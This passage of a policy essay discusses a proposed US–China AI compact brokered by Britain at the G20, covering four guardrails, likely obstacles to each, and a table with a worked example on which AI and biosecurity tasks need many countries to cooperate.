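1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
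2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Both countries signing the Compact would prove little by itself. All G20 members, including China, backed an American-led text on technology policy in September, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). That text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), calls for members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", and it encourages only voluntary international cooperation. China evidently found these principles acceptable, since it was willing to object to parts of a G20 finance statement in the same week, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global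 trade* (2026) noted.

The first guardrail should be easy to agree on, because Xi already speaks of human control in similar terms and Bessent wants to preserve human judgement. The second is harder but follows from the incident channel. Each government could promise to make developers report serious incidents to its own authorities, which would also give the two governments information to share through the channel.

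The third will probably cause the most trouble. Before the September meeting, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Existing bodies such as CAISI could do the checking instead, but CAISI depends on developers' consent. In China, an institute that relies on the state for money and permission would struggle to show that it was independent. Neither country is likely to admit the other's experts.

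A strict reading of the fourth would rule out publishing the weights of any dangerous model. Beijing would resist that, and so might American companies that publish their own weights. The drafters could instead require developers to test a model and reduce its most dangerous abilities before publishing its weights.

Britain's own position may also cause difficulty. Burnham has presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), but his UN speech that same week included news of an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Chinese officials could reasonably question whether Britain is impartial. Britain can reply that it brought China to Bletchley when many of its allies had doubts.

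Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes the plan as a possible "coalition of the willing" and notes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. A coalition could still share tests and warnings, but without the United States it would leave out about three-quarters of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate.

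Whether the text gives each government a task and a deadline would be a better test than the signatures. For example, each could require incident reports from its developers by the end of 2027 and publish the number it received. By signing that, both countries would accept an obligation that others could at least partly check. A text that only repeated the principle of human control would add nothing to what Xi says already. An early sign may come this month, when Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami.

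### Which tasks need many countries

How many countries need to cooperate depends on where the danger can start. Large training runs need rare and expensive equipment, so two governments can control most of them. Dangerous biological work can take place in far more countries, and an outbreak in any of them could spread to all the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 countries have laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and that each country has a 0.2% chance a year of a serious leak or theft. The chance of at least one a year is then about 18% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). If the United States and China made their own laboratories perfectly safe, the chance would fall only to 17.8%. If all 100 countries halved their risk instead, it would fall to 9.5%. The real risk is not so evenly spread, and the two countries do a large share of the world's biological research, so their own precautions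 would help more than this example suggests, but would leave most countries' laboratories unchanged.

AI adds to this problem if a model can help someone with little training use what they steal or buy. If one DNA supplier turns someone away, they can try another in a country with no screening.

| Task | Countries needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of AI accidents | Two to start, then countries that host large data centres | A mistaken retaliation between these two would be the most dangerous |
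| Requiring a commander to approve attacks on each other | Two | The promise concerns only their own forces |
| Comparing ways to contain a model during tests | Two, though others could contribute | Any laboratory can use a better method |
| Limiting the largest training runs | Two to start, then data-centre hosts and makers of chips and chipmaking machines | A company could move its training abroad |
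| Stopping criminals who use AI for cyberattacks | Many | Criminals, victims and rented servers may all be in different countries |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | All the main arms producers | An army will not give up a weapon its enemies can buy |
| Securing biological laboratories and screening DNA orders | Nearly every country with a laboratory or a supplier | The least careful one sets the level of safety |

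For the biological tasks, the two governments could first require their own DNA suppliers to screen orders, then propose a common standard in a wider forum. The World Health Organization publishes guidance on laboratory security, but the United States left the organization in January 2026. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has nearly 190 members and no system for checking compliance. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce that convention using AI. He rarely asks for stronger international checks, so Chinese officials could begin by asking for details of his proposal.
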